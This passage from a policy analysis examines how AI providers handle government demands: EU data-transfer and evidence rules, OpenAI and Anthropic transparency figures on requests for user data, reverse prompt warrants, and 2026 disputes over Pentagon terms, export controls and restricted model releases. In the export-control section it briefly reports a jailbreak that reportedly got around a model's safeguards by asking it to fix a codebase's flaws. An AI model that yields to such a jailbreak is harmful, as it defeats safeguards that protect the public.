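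Publicity seems to have changed Britain's demand more than Apple's response. Apple might well have withdrawn the setting even if the order had not leaked, but Britain would have had less reason to narrow the order if the US administration had not objected. British users, who had no such ally, still lost the stronger encryption. The gag also let Britain choose who could hear about the dispute. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

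The public learned of the notice through a leak, not a company report. Requiring AI providers to publish government demands would not lead them to disclose orders like this one unless the requirement also overrode the ban on disclosing them.

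## European rules on government orders and access requests

Several European Union rules specify how a company must respond to a government demand and what it must record about it. Comparing them with a rule that only requires a count of demands helps show what a duty to act adds.

### Clause 15

In *Schrems II* (July 2020), the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let American companies receive Europeans' personal data, because US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Companies could still send data abroad under standard contractual clauses, a fixed text that the sender and recipient both sign, but only if the data kept a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The European Commission rewrote the clauses in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). Clause 15 sets out what the recipient must do when its own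 government seeks the data.

| Step | What the recipient must do | Can the person whose data it is enforce this? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Promptly tell the sender and, where possible, the person about a binding demand or any direct government access it discovers | Yes |
| Contest a gag | Use its best efforts to get permission to tell them, and keep proof | Yes |
| Report totals | Regularly give the sender figures on demands, challenges and outcomes, where local law allows | No |
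| Keep records | Keep this information for the length of the contract and show it to the regulator on request | No |
| Review | Check whether the demand is lawful and write down the assessment | Yes |
| Challenge | Contest the demand, and appeal, if there are reasonable grounds to think it unlawful | Yes |
| Minimize | Hand over the least that a reasonable reading of the demand permits | Yes |

A recipient that challenges a demand must also ask the court to suspend it, and can't hand over the data until the procedural rules require it to. Reddit chose to contest the ICE subpoenas. If it had received the same data under these clauses, it would have had to review each subpoena and challenge any it had reasonable grounds to think unlawful.

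The sender can enforce every step. It can claim damages, it must suspend transfers if the recipient breaks the clauses, and it can end the contract if the recipient hasn't fixed the breach within a month. The recipient also accepts the authority of an EU data-protection regulator, which can audit it and order changes. People whose data are involved can sue in the country where they live and claim compensation, but these rights are of little use if nobody tells them about the demand. They can't enforce the steps on totals and records, which are the two most like a disclosure-only duty.

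The clauses don't cover all the data an American AI provider holds. Companies can't use them where EU data-protection law applies directly to the recipient's processing, which can happen when a provider offers its service to people in the EU. In 2023 the Commission also approved a successor to Privacy Shield, allowing participating US companies to receive data without the clauses.

### What a duty to challenge adds

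In the earlier model, a provider refused a demand when p × L, the expected loss from complying, was greater than C, the cost of refusing. Let D be what the provider would lose if someone held it liable for complying with a demand it should have contested, and let q be the chance of that. The provider now contests the demand when

p × L + q × D > C

Suppose, again only for illustration, that p × L is $0.5 million, as it was before any reporting duty. If D is $5 million and q is 0.1, the threshold doubles to $1 million. Legitimation does less damage here because a court can still award compensation for a breach the public no longer cares about.

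But q is close to zero if nobody learns of the demand, so a duty to challenge depends heavily on the notices and records that go with it. The duty also adds nothing when the demand is plainly lawful, because the provider then doesn't have to contest it.

### Can a contract resist a foreign law?

The main objection to Clause 15 is that a contract between two companies can't bind a foreign government. The court accepted this in *Schrems II*, and the clause's drafters largely did too. The recipient has to notify people and report totals only as far as local law allows, and it judges whether a demand is lawful mainly by its own country's law. If a Section 702 directive is valid under US law, the recipient will probably have to comply, even if European judges think the program goes too far.

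The regulator's right to see the records has no such exception. An American company under a FISA gag order could therefore have to break either its contract or US law.

The clauses deal with lawful but excessive surveillance by stopping the transfer. Both companies promise at the outset that they have no reason to think local law will prevent the recipient from keeping to the clauses. If that changes, the recipient must tell the sender, and the sender must suspend the transfer unless another safeguard, such as encryption, solves the problem. This does little to protect data already abroad, but it can prevent further transfers.

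This remedy was slow. Meta went on sending European Facebook users' data to the United States for almost three years after the judgment. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers, because it found that even the new clauses did not make up for the weaknesses in US law. The successor to Privacy Shield took effect that July, before the suspension deadline, so Meta never had to stop the transfers.

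Austria's regulator had already doubted that disclosure could protect people from demands that US law allowed. In a December 2021 decision on Google Analytics, a tool for measuring website traffic, it could not see how Google's promises to notify users, publish transparency reports and carefully examine each request would provide that protection. The case involved an older version of the clauses, but the reasoning also applies to the reporting steps in Clause 15.

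*Schrems II* helped change what the US government does. In October 2022 President Biden signed an order that limited electronic surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a body to review Europeans' complaints. The administration wanted to restore a secure legal basis for transatlantic data flows. The pressure came from a court's power to stop those flows, which publishing the number of government demands could not have done.

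It is much less clear whether companies now contest more demands. In November 2020 Microsoft promised to challenge every government request for the data of business and public-sector customers where it had a lawful basis. The rise in Microsoft's rejections described earlier doesn't show whether it kept this promise, because the latest figures cover only consumer accounts. Anthropic also promises to challenge or reject requests that are too broad, vague or legally deficient, but the table in its report doesn't count challenges.

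Clause 15 requires recipients to collect much of the necessary evidence, including how many demands they challenged and the outcomes. But they only have to give it to the sender and, on request, to the regulator. If they had to publish the same figures, outsiders could check whether the duty to challenge works.

### Foreign demands for business data

The standard clauses protect only personal data. Since 12 September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also restricted foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU, such as a manufacturer's designs. The restrictions apply to "data processing services", which include cloud hosting and online software. Many AI services for businesses probably qualify, though the Act does not settle this.

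Under the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, providers must take adequate technical, legal and organizational measures to prevent access that would conflict with EU or national law. If a foreign authority orders such access and no treaty covers the order, the provider may comply only if all of these are true:

- The foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, give reasons and explain why they are proportionate.
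- A court there can review the provider's objection.
- That court can take proper account of the legal interests that European law protects.

A provider that isn't sure whether an order meets the conditions can ask a national authority for its opinion, and it must ask if it thinks the order may affect national security or defense. If the authority finds that the conditions are not met, or doesn't reply within a month, the provider may reject the order. If the conditions are met, it must hand over the minimum amount of data. It must also tell the customer before complying, except while a law enforcement investigation requires secrecy.

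This is stronger than a contract, because a provider can show a foreign judge a statute and perhaps an official opinion. But it doesn't settle the conflict, because the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law against disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. A provider with staff and assets in both places may have to choose which government to disobey.

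The Data Act regulates how providers respond to government demands more than what they disclose about them. Providers must publish which country's law governs their infrastructure and describe their safeguards in general terms, but they don't have to count the demands they receive or reject. Customers can complain to national authorities, which can penalize violations. But without those counts, it will be hard to tell how often providers use their right to refuse.

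### Orders from one EU country to another

The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, requires providers to act on government orders and mostly pushes them to comply. It lets authorities in one EU country order a provider's office or legal representative in another to hand over data for a criminal case, wherever the data are stored. A prosecutor can approve an order for account details, but an order for content needs a judge's approval. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, the provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

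Governments can fine a provider up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $200 million, which is 20 times the value of L in the earlier model. The regulation also protects a provider that complies in good faith from liability to its users.

A provider can tell the authorities that an order contains obvious errors, is impossible to carry out, or may breach legal privilege or press freedom. If the authorities move to enforce the order, the provider can also object that the wrong official issued it, that the offense doesn't qualify, or that the service isn't covered. The authorities decide whether the objection succeeds. In exceptional cases, they can also decline to enforce an order that clearly violates a fundamental right, but the provider can't object on that ground. The provider also has no general right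 to refuse an order it considers disproportionate.

Here, a second government does much of the checking that Clause 15 assigns to the company. A country that orders a provider to hand over content must usually notify the country where the provider has its office or representative, which then has ten days to object. The ordering country need not give notice if it has good reason to think that the crime took place on its own territory and that the person whose data it wants lives there.

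An American provider may also face a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars it from giving users' messages to a foreign government. The provider has ten days to explain the conflict. If the issuing authority wants to maintain the order, a court in its country must review it, and the provider can wait for the ruling before complying. The court can uphold the order even if it finds that US law forbids disclosure. EU law can therefore require providers to break foreign law to obey European orders, although it also tells them to resist some foreign orders for data stored in Europe.

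Each country must record the number of orders its authorities issued, the number that providers fulfilled and the number that another country refused, with the reasons. Providers may publish their own figures but don't have to. The Commission must compile and publish the countries' figures each year, apparently starting in 2028, broken down by country and type of provider. It doesn't have to name companies, so readers may be unable to see which ones object most often.

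It isn't settled whether the EU e-Evidence Regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with one another, or for which storing users' data is "a defining component". A chatbot with a long saved history might meet the second test. Enforcement may be uneven at first. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) notes that many countries, including the Netherlands, still had significant gaps in their national rules when the regulation took effect.

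### A count of zero

The Digital Services Act's rule on counting government orders is much closer to a disclosure-only duty. According to the European Commission, online intermediaries have had to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year since February 2024. The report must count orders from national authorities to act against illegal content or provide information about users.

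OpenAI received no such orders in 2025, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The filing covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT), the Sora 1 video generator and a developer forum. It does not list the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also reported none for February to December 2024.

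Anthropic's first filing runs from May to December 2025 and covers only "some aspects" of its Claude.ai service. Its overview, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), doesn't give the number of orders. The figures are in a separate template.

European authorities do send such orders to other companies. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* for its App Store reports 473 orders to provide information in the first half of 2025, about 90% of them from Germany, France and Spain. A separate Apple filing for iCloud reports 1,840.

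OpenAI's count of zero could mean that no European authority asked it for anything, or that authorities asked in ways that fall outside the Act's definitions. OpenAI voluntarily reported 309 requests for user data, including emergency requests, in the second half of 2025, but that total doesn't show whether any came from Europe. Its policy also allows the US parent company to answer some foreign legal process directly.

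Other companies' totals depend on which orders count under the Digital Services Act. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) includes only orders that meet the conditions in two articles of the Act, and Google publishes other government requests elsewhere. Free, a French telecoms company, warns that its totals are only indicative because it can't always tell whether an order falls under the Act.

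National regulators could help check these figures. The Competition Authority of Luxembourg notes that each country's coordinator must publish the number and types of orders its authorities issued. If the national totals were much higher than the companies' combined figures, someone would be misclassifying orders, but the totals wouldn't show which company.

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and stricter duties for OpenAI start in January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). These duties include independent audits, which could test how OpenAI decides what counts as an order. The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, and it remains unclear how far the duties apply to ordinary conversations that don't involve a web search. Claude has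 no such designation, and Anthropic said its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold of 45 million in the six months to October 2025.

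## OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on requests for user data

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish half-yearly counts of government requests for user data, so the figures can't show how a legal duty to disclose would change the companies' responses. They are still the most direct evidence of how AI providers respond when a government asks for someone's chats.

Disclosure rates are in brackets, and dashes mark missing figures. The counts for early 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which doesn't give outcomes.

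| Company and period | Non-content requests | Some data disclosed | Content requests | Some data disclosed | Emergency requests | Some data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2024 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2024 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 13 | 10 (77%) | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Jul–Dec 2025 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 75 | 62 (83%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
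| OpenAI, Jan–Jun 2026 | 620 | – | 146 | – | 28 | – |
| Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2024 | 1 | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2025 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 2 | 2 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

These counts exclude US national-security demands. OpenAI reported 0–249 of those for the second half of 2025, so its total for that period was between 309 and 558.

When Anthropic (2026) updated its transparency hub on 23 July, it gave figures up to June for banned accounts and child-safety reports, but its latest report on government requests ended in December 2025. A legal duty to disclose could at least set a deadline for publishing reports on government requests.

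### How fast requests are growing

Requests to OpenAI for non-content data rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 57 in late 2024 to 620 in early 2026, and requests for content grew at almost the same rate. Growth may be speeding up, since the total for all three types of request grew by an average factor of 2.1 per half-year between late 2024 and late 2025, then by 2.6 in the next half-year.

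Requests may have grown faster because police learned that they can ask OpenAI for user data. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) predicted that requests would climb once other agencies heard that OpenAI held useful data and complied with valid warrants. The faster growth since then fits that prediction, but one half-year of data is limited evidence, and growth in ChatGPT's use could explain some of the rise.

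OpenAI still receives very few requests for a service of ChatGPT's size. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI received roughly one request for every 2.6 million of them in the second half of that year. Even in early 2026 it received only four or five a day, fewer than Reddit received a year earlier. OpenAI's lawyers should therefore still have time to read each request properly, but they won't for long if the number keeps doubling every six months.

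### What the disclosure rates show

OpenAI's disclosure rates show no clear trend. Its rate for non-content requests went from 75% in late 2024 to 65% in late 2025, which might look like growing resistance. But the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ requests, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 57 requests in one period and 224 in the other, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. The rate fell 10 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The formula also assumes that requests are independent. If one agency sent a batch of subpoenas with the same mistake, the rate would be even less certain.

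In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data for 83% of content requests, 65% of non-content requests and only one of ten emergency requests. These rates follow the company's legal discretion, which is smallest for warrants and greatest in emergencies. If OpenAI fought hardest over the most sensitive data, its rate for content should be lower than its rate for account details. Anthropic's rates differ in the same direction but are based on very few requests.

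This fits the earlier model, in which a provider refuses more often when refusing would harm it less. But warrants may also be better prepared than subpoenas. Criminals have also posed as police to send technology companies fake emergency requests, and a company that rejected those would be stopping fraud rather than resisting a government.

Microsoft reports refusals separately from searches that found nothing, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not. Anthropic provided no data for 13 of the 20 non-content requests it received in late 2025. It may have rejected all 13, found no matching account for any of them, or told some agencies to ask the customer directly. Some requests may also have been pending when the period ended. If a company counts pending requests as undisclosed, a rapid rise in requests will by itself lower its disclosure rate.

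The companies also count accounts differently. OpenAI reports the number of accounts whose data it disclosed. For non-content requests in late 2025, that was 307, or about two for each successful request. Anthropic reports 55 accounts for its 20 non-content requests, apparently including accounts for which it provided no data.

No public figures show how either company responded to government demands before it began publishing these reports, so even a steep fall in the disclosure rate would be weak evidence that publishing changed its responses.

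### Searches that start from a prompt

In 2025 Homeland Security investigators asked OpenAI to identify a user from ChatGPT prompts, whereas investigators use an ordinary warrant to get the contents of an account they can already name. They were looking for the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and described some prompts and replies. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes, but they gave the investigators a way to find out who the administrator was.

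In *U.S. v. Hoehner*, the investigators obtained a warrant for information on whoever had typed the prompts, including other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) calls this the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. Others may still be under seal.

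Pfefferkorn calls this a "reverse prompt warrant" and thinks this one was properly limited. It covered only the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. A chatbot rarely produces the same long answer twice, so a long reply can usually identify the account that received it.

A search for a short, common question could identify many users. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had typed it, the search would return 800 people, and police might want only one of them. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who googled the address of an arson. It might identify the arsonist, but also party guests and someone delivering a pizza.

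In OpenAI's report, the Homeland Security warrant would look like any other content request that led to data from one account. A warrant that returned 800 accounts would at least show up in the number of accounts. But neither figure would show how many people's conversations OpenAI had searched to find a match. OpenAI hasn't made public how it found the account in this case.

OpenAI's policy may offer some protection because it requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A request based on a prompt arguably does this if the prompt leads to one account, but it doesn't if 800 people typed the prompt. A company policy can't cancel a warrant, though, so OpenAI would have to ask a court to quash or narrow it. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would do so if the prompts concerned a protest or an abortion.

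The Supreme Court's ruling on geofence warrants in *Chatrie* may help users, but it concerned location data. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn doubted that any outcome would settle how the Constitution applies to searches of AI prompts, because lower courts had read the Court's last major ruling on digital searches narrowly.

### What a company keeps

Chatbot companies can hold unusually revealing records. At the Global Network Initiative discussion that Abdalla describes, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. Companies may also keep what their systems have inferred about a user.

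AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, add to this. An agent connected to someone's email, workplace chat and browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords. Police would normally need to approach an email company for the person's emails and an employer for their workplace chats, but they might get copies of both from the AI provider if it has kept them.

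OpenAI's content and non-content categories don't clearly cover all of this. For example, the company tries to predict which users are under 18. That prediction is neither something the user typed nor an ordinary account detail, so readers can't tell which category would include a demand for it.

How much user data a government can obtain may depend far more on how long a company keeps it than on how many requests the company receives. If a user sends a chatbot 20 messages a day, a company that deletes messages after 30 days has 600 when a warrant arrives, while a company that has kept three years' worth has 21,900. Both companies would report one content request and one account.

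Deleting data has drawbacks, however, because chatbots are more useful when they remember past conversations, and staff need records to investigate dangerous behavior. Participants in the discussion also raised encryption as a way to limit access, though how well it protects data depends on how a company builds it.

In a preservation request, a government agency asks a company to set aside a copy of an account's data so that it isn't deleted, usually for 90 days, while the agency gets the legal process needed to see it. Anthropic counted seven such requests in late 2025. They covered 29 accounts, more than half as many as its non-content requests covered. OpenAI's policy is to honor valid preservation requests, but its report has no figure for them.

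Private lawsuits can have a much larger effect. In May 2025 the judge handling evidence in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. In the podcast episode *Navigating the Carpenter Trap* (Warren, 2026), the defense lawyer Ernesto Cerimele discussed the risk that police would seek the saved logs, which could reveal people's politics, health and legal strategy. The order greatly increased what a warrant could reach while it was in force, but it didn't add to the count of government requests because no government had made one.

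A provider may therefore protect its users better by deleting chats than by fighting demands. Its transparency report would reflect the deletions only as a lower disclosure rate, which many readers would mistake for a rise in refusals.

### What the two companies promise

Anthropic's promise to challenge or reject defective demands is firmer than anything in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI sets conditions for handing over data but doesn't explicitly promise to go to court. One condition, already in the version that OpenAI (2024) published, is that the legal process must be consistent with international human rights norms. This could give OpenAI grounds to refuse a repressive government's demand even when the demand is valid under that country's law. Anthropic's promise is mainly about legal defects and scope, so it is less clear that it would cover such a case.

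Both companies promise to notify users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. OpenAI also promises to notify them once a gag order expires, which Anthropic's reports don't mention. But OpenAI has a wider exception, because it can withhold notice when it thinks notice would be "counterproductive", for example if someone has taken over the account. The ICE subpoenas suggest that notice may matter more than a promise to contest demands.

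OpenAI's users get different protection depending on where they live. Most deal with its US company, which will give American authorities account details in response to a subpoena. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with OpenAI Ireland, which requires Irish authorities to get a judge's authorization even for a name and email address. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation could weaken that protection if it covers chatbots, because it lets a prosecutor in another EU country approve an order for account details.

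There seems to be no public record of either company asking a court to quash a government demand for a user's chats. Courts often seal these cases, so either company may have done so without the public knowing, and a company can sometimes get a demand narrowed by calling the agency. Still, no known court case has tested Anthropic's promise to challenge bad requests, and the 13 requests for non-content data that led to no disclosure are only weak evidence that it keeps the promise.

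Pfefferkorn has also asked whether OpenAI's close ties to the Trump administration affect how it responds to federal demands. The published figures don't help answer this question because they don't separate federal from state requests, or even American from foreign ones.

### Other AI providers

Google, Microsoft and Meta run widely used chatbots and have published request counts for more than a decade, but their company-wide totals combine services as different as email, social media and cloud storage. A warrant for someone's whole Google account might produce conversations with its Gemini chatbot as well as email, and it would count as one request whether or not the person had ever used Gemini. Google's total in early 2024 was about 300 times OpenAI's two years later, so even a large rise in demands for Gemini chats could leave Google's total almost unchanged. A reporting duty for AI providers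 would be of little use here unless it required separate figures for chatbots.

xAI has a vaguer policy than OpenAI. It requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", according to Pfefferkorn, and this wording doesn't make clear whether a subpoena would be enough to get a user's prompts. The FBI did use a warrant in the one known case.

Comparing providers in different countries would be even harder. A high disclosure rate at DeepSeek, which is based in China, would probably reflect Chinese law more than the company's own choices.

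### Reports to police that no government demanded

OpenAI also gives information to the police on its own initiative. It made more than 200 referrals about possible violence between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). By comparison, it disclosed data in response to 209 government requests in the whole second half of 2025. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for referrals, so it isn't clear whether they are rising.

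OpenAI refers users to law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method or a time. In one case, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill their eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where the authorities held the farmer for 54 days. The farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and objects that OpenAI supplied only the prompts, without ChatGPT's replies.

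OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material to the center, which makes the reports available to police.

OpenAI's own staff decide when to make a referral to police about violence, and no judge reviews the decision first, though there are good reasons to warn police about a threat to a child. The figures on government requests alone badly understate how often OpenAI passes on information about its users. Some referrals may also lead to a warrant for the rest of the account, which would add to the growth in requests.

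Governments could also use this route. An official who persuades a company to refer more users needs fewer subpoenas, and the persuasion won't appear in any count of demands. OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to reporting how many referrals it makes or which countries receive them.

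## Government demands to change, release or withhold AI models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's half-yearly reports count only government requests for user data. They leave out demands to loosen a model's restrictions, delay a release or cut off a group of customers, although one such demand can affect every user a company has. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude and had to switch off its two most powerful models, but neither event adds to its count of government requests.

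The public knows about the demands described here because the companies announced them or reporters found out. Companies may have quietly agreed to others.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and fire on it without a person deciding. The Pentagon worked under these terms for two years, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

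That fall it told Anthropic to drop all the restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations that followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military.

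On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use while also claiming that it couldn't do without it.

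Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the government had made refusing roughly ten times as expensive as losing the contract alone.

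### Did Anthropic pay for refusing or for going public?

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. On 27 August the California court set aside the first designation and found the wider bans unlawful too. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

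On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a 2018 government purchasing law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because Anthropic trains its restrictions into each new version of Claude and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage", Henderson read the word as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

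The rulings conflict less over the statutes than they appear to. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But the rulings contradict each other on why the Pentagon acted, and that disagreement matters more for a disclosure duty.

The California court found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for making the dispute public. Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have mentioned a supply-chain risk until the talks were in the news. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo justifying the designation, said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close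 here." That email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the Pentagon's weapons.

The appeals court concluded that Anthropic's speech had not caused the exclusion. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the court notes that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term.

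The courts disagreed partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The same mixed evidence could therefore lead to opposite results.

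Anthropic's refusal probably triggered the punishment, since Hegseth's ultimatum depended on whether the company accepted the term and came two days before Amodei's statement. But the publicity probably made the punishment harsher. Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media before the Pentagon had made the formal findings the law requires, and in their posts they dwelt on Anthropic's attitude and ideology. If that is right, a company that has to publish a demand could be punished more harshly for refusing it than one that can refuse quietly.

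On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the petition was pending and the second designation remained in force.

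The strength of the government's case doesn't depend on its motives. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, agrees that the words "national security" should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can't expect to embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Someone who accepts this would still want to know which suppliers had asked for such a veto and how the Pentagon had responded, so the case for disclosure doesn't require siding with Anthropic.

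### The order to cut off foreigners

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order used export controls, which restrict what companies can send or make available to foreigners. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

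The department's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of it and argued that other companies' public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, gives a more alarming account, in which the order reportedly followed an Amazon report about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, which made the White House worry about China. The public can't tell which account is closer to the truth, because the government has not published its evidence.

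Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it on the same day. It said in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". The statement gave no date for restoring access. Anthropic could hardly have kept the demand secret, since all its customers had lost access to Fable 5.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

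Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI announced that only a small group of partners would get its new GPT-5.6 models at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says it did this at the US government's request. According to Quartz (2026), the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The government wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners.

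OpenAI cited no law that required the limit. Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June, but Fortune (2026) reports that it told agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. The framework was not ready when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI set no end date for the limit and said only that it planned to make the models generally available "in the coming weeks".

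OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer networks. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company presented the limit as a stopgap until the government settled on a process for reviewing new models.

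Stratfor's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) dates the first press report of the request to 25 June, the day before OpenAI's post. OpenAI might well have disclosed the request anyway, since customers would have wondered why they couldn't use the new models.

The post also made the government's role sound smaller than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described it to staff. In the post, OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Information reports that Altman wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If officials only receive a list of partners, OpenAI still decides who gets the model, but if they approve each customer, the decision is theirs. A duty that let companies describe demands in their own words could produce many reports like OpenAI's post, which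 are accurate but vague about who made the decisions.

### What refusing would have cost

| Demand | Could the company lawfully refuse? | Cost of refusing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: allow all lawful uses of Claude | Yes | Billions of dollars in revenue, by Anthropic's estimate | Refused publicly |
| Commerce Department: cut off foreign nationals | Only by getting a court to block the order | Penalties for breaking export controls | Complied and objected |
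| White House offices: limit GPT-5.6 | Apparently | None that anyone stated | Complied and objected |

The earlier model, which compares a provider's expected loss from complying (p × L) with its loss from refusing (C), easily explains the Commerce case. Violating export controls can be a crime, so C was as prohibitive as it is for refusing a warrant.

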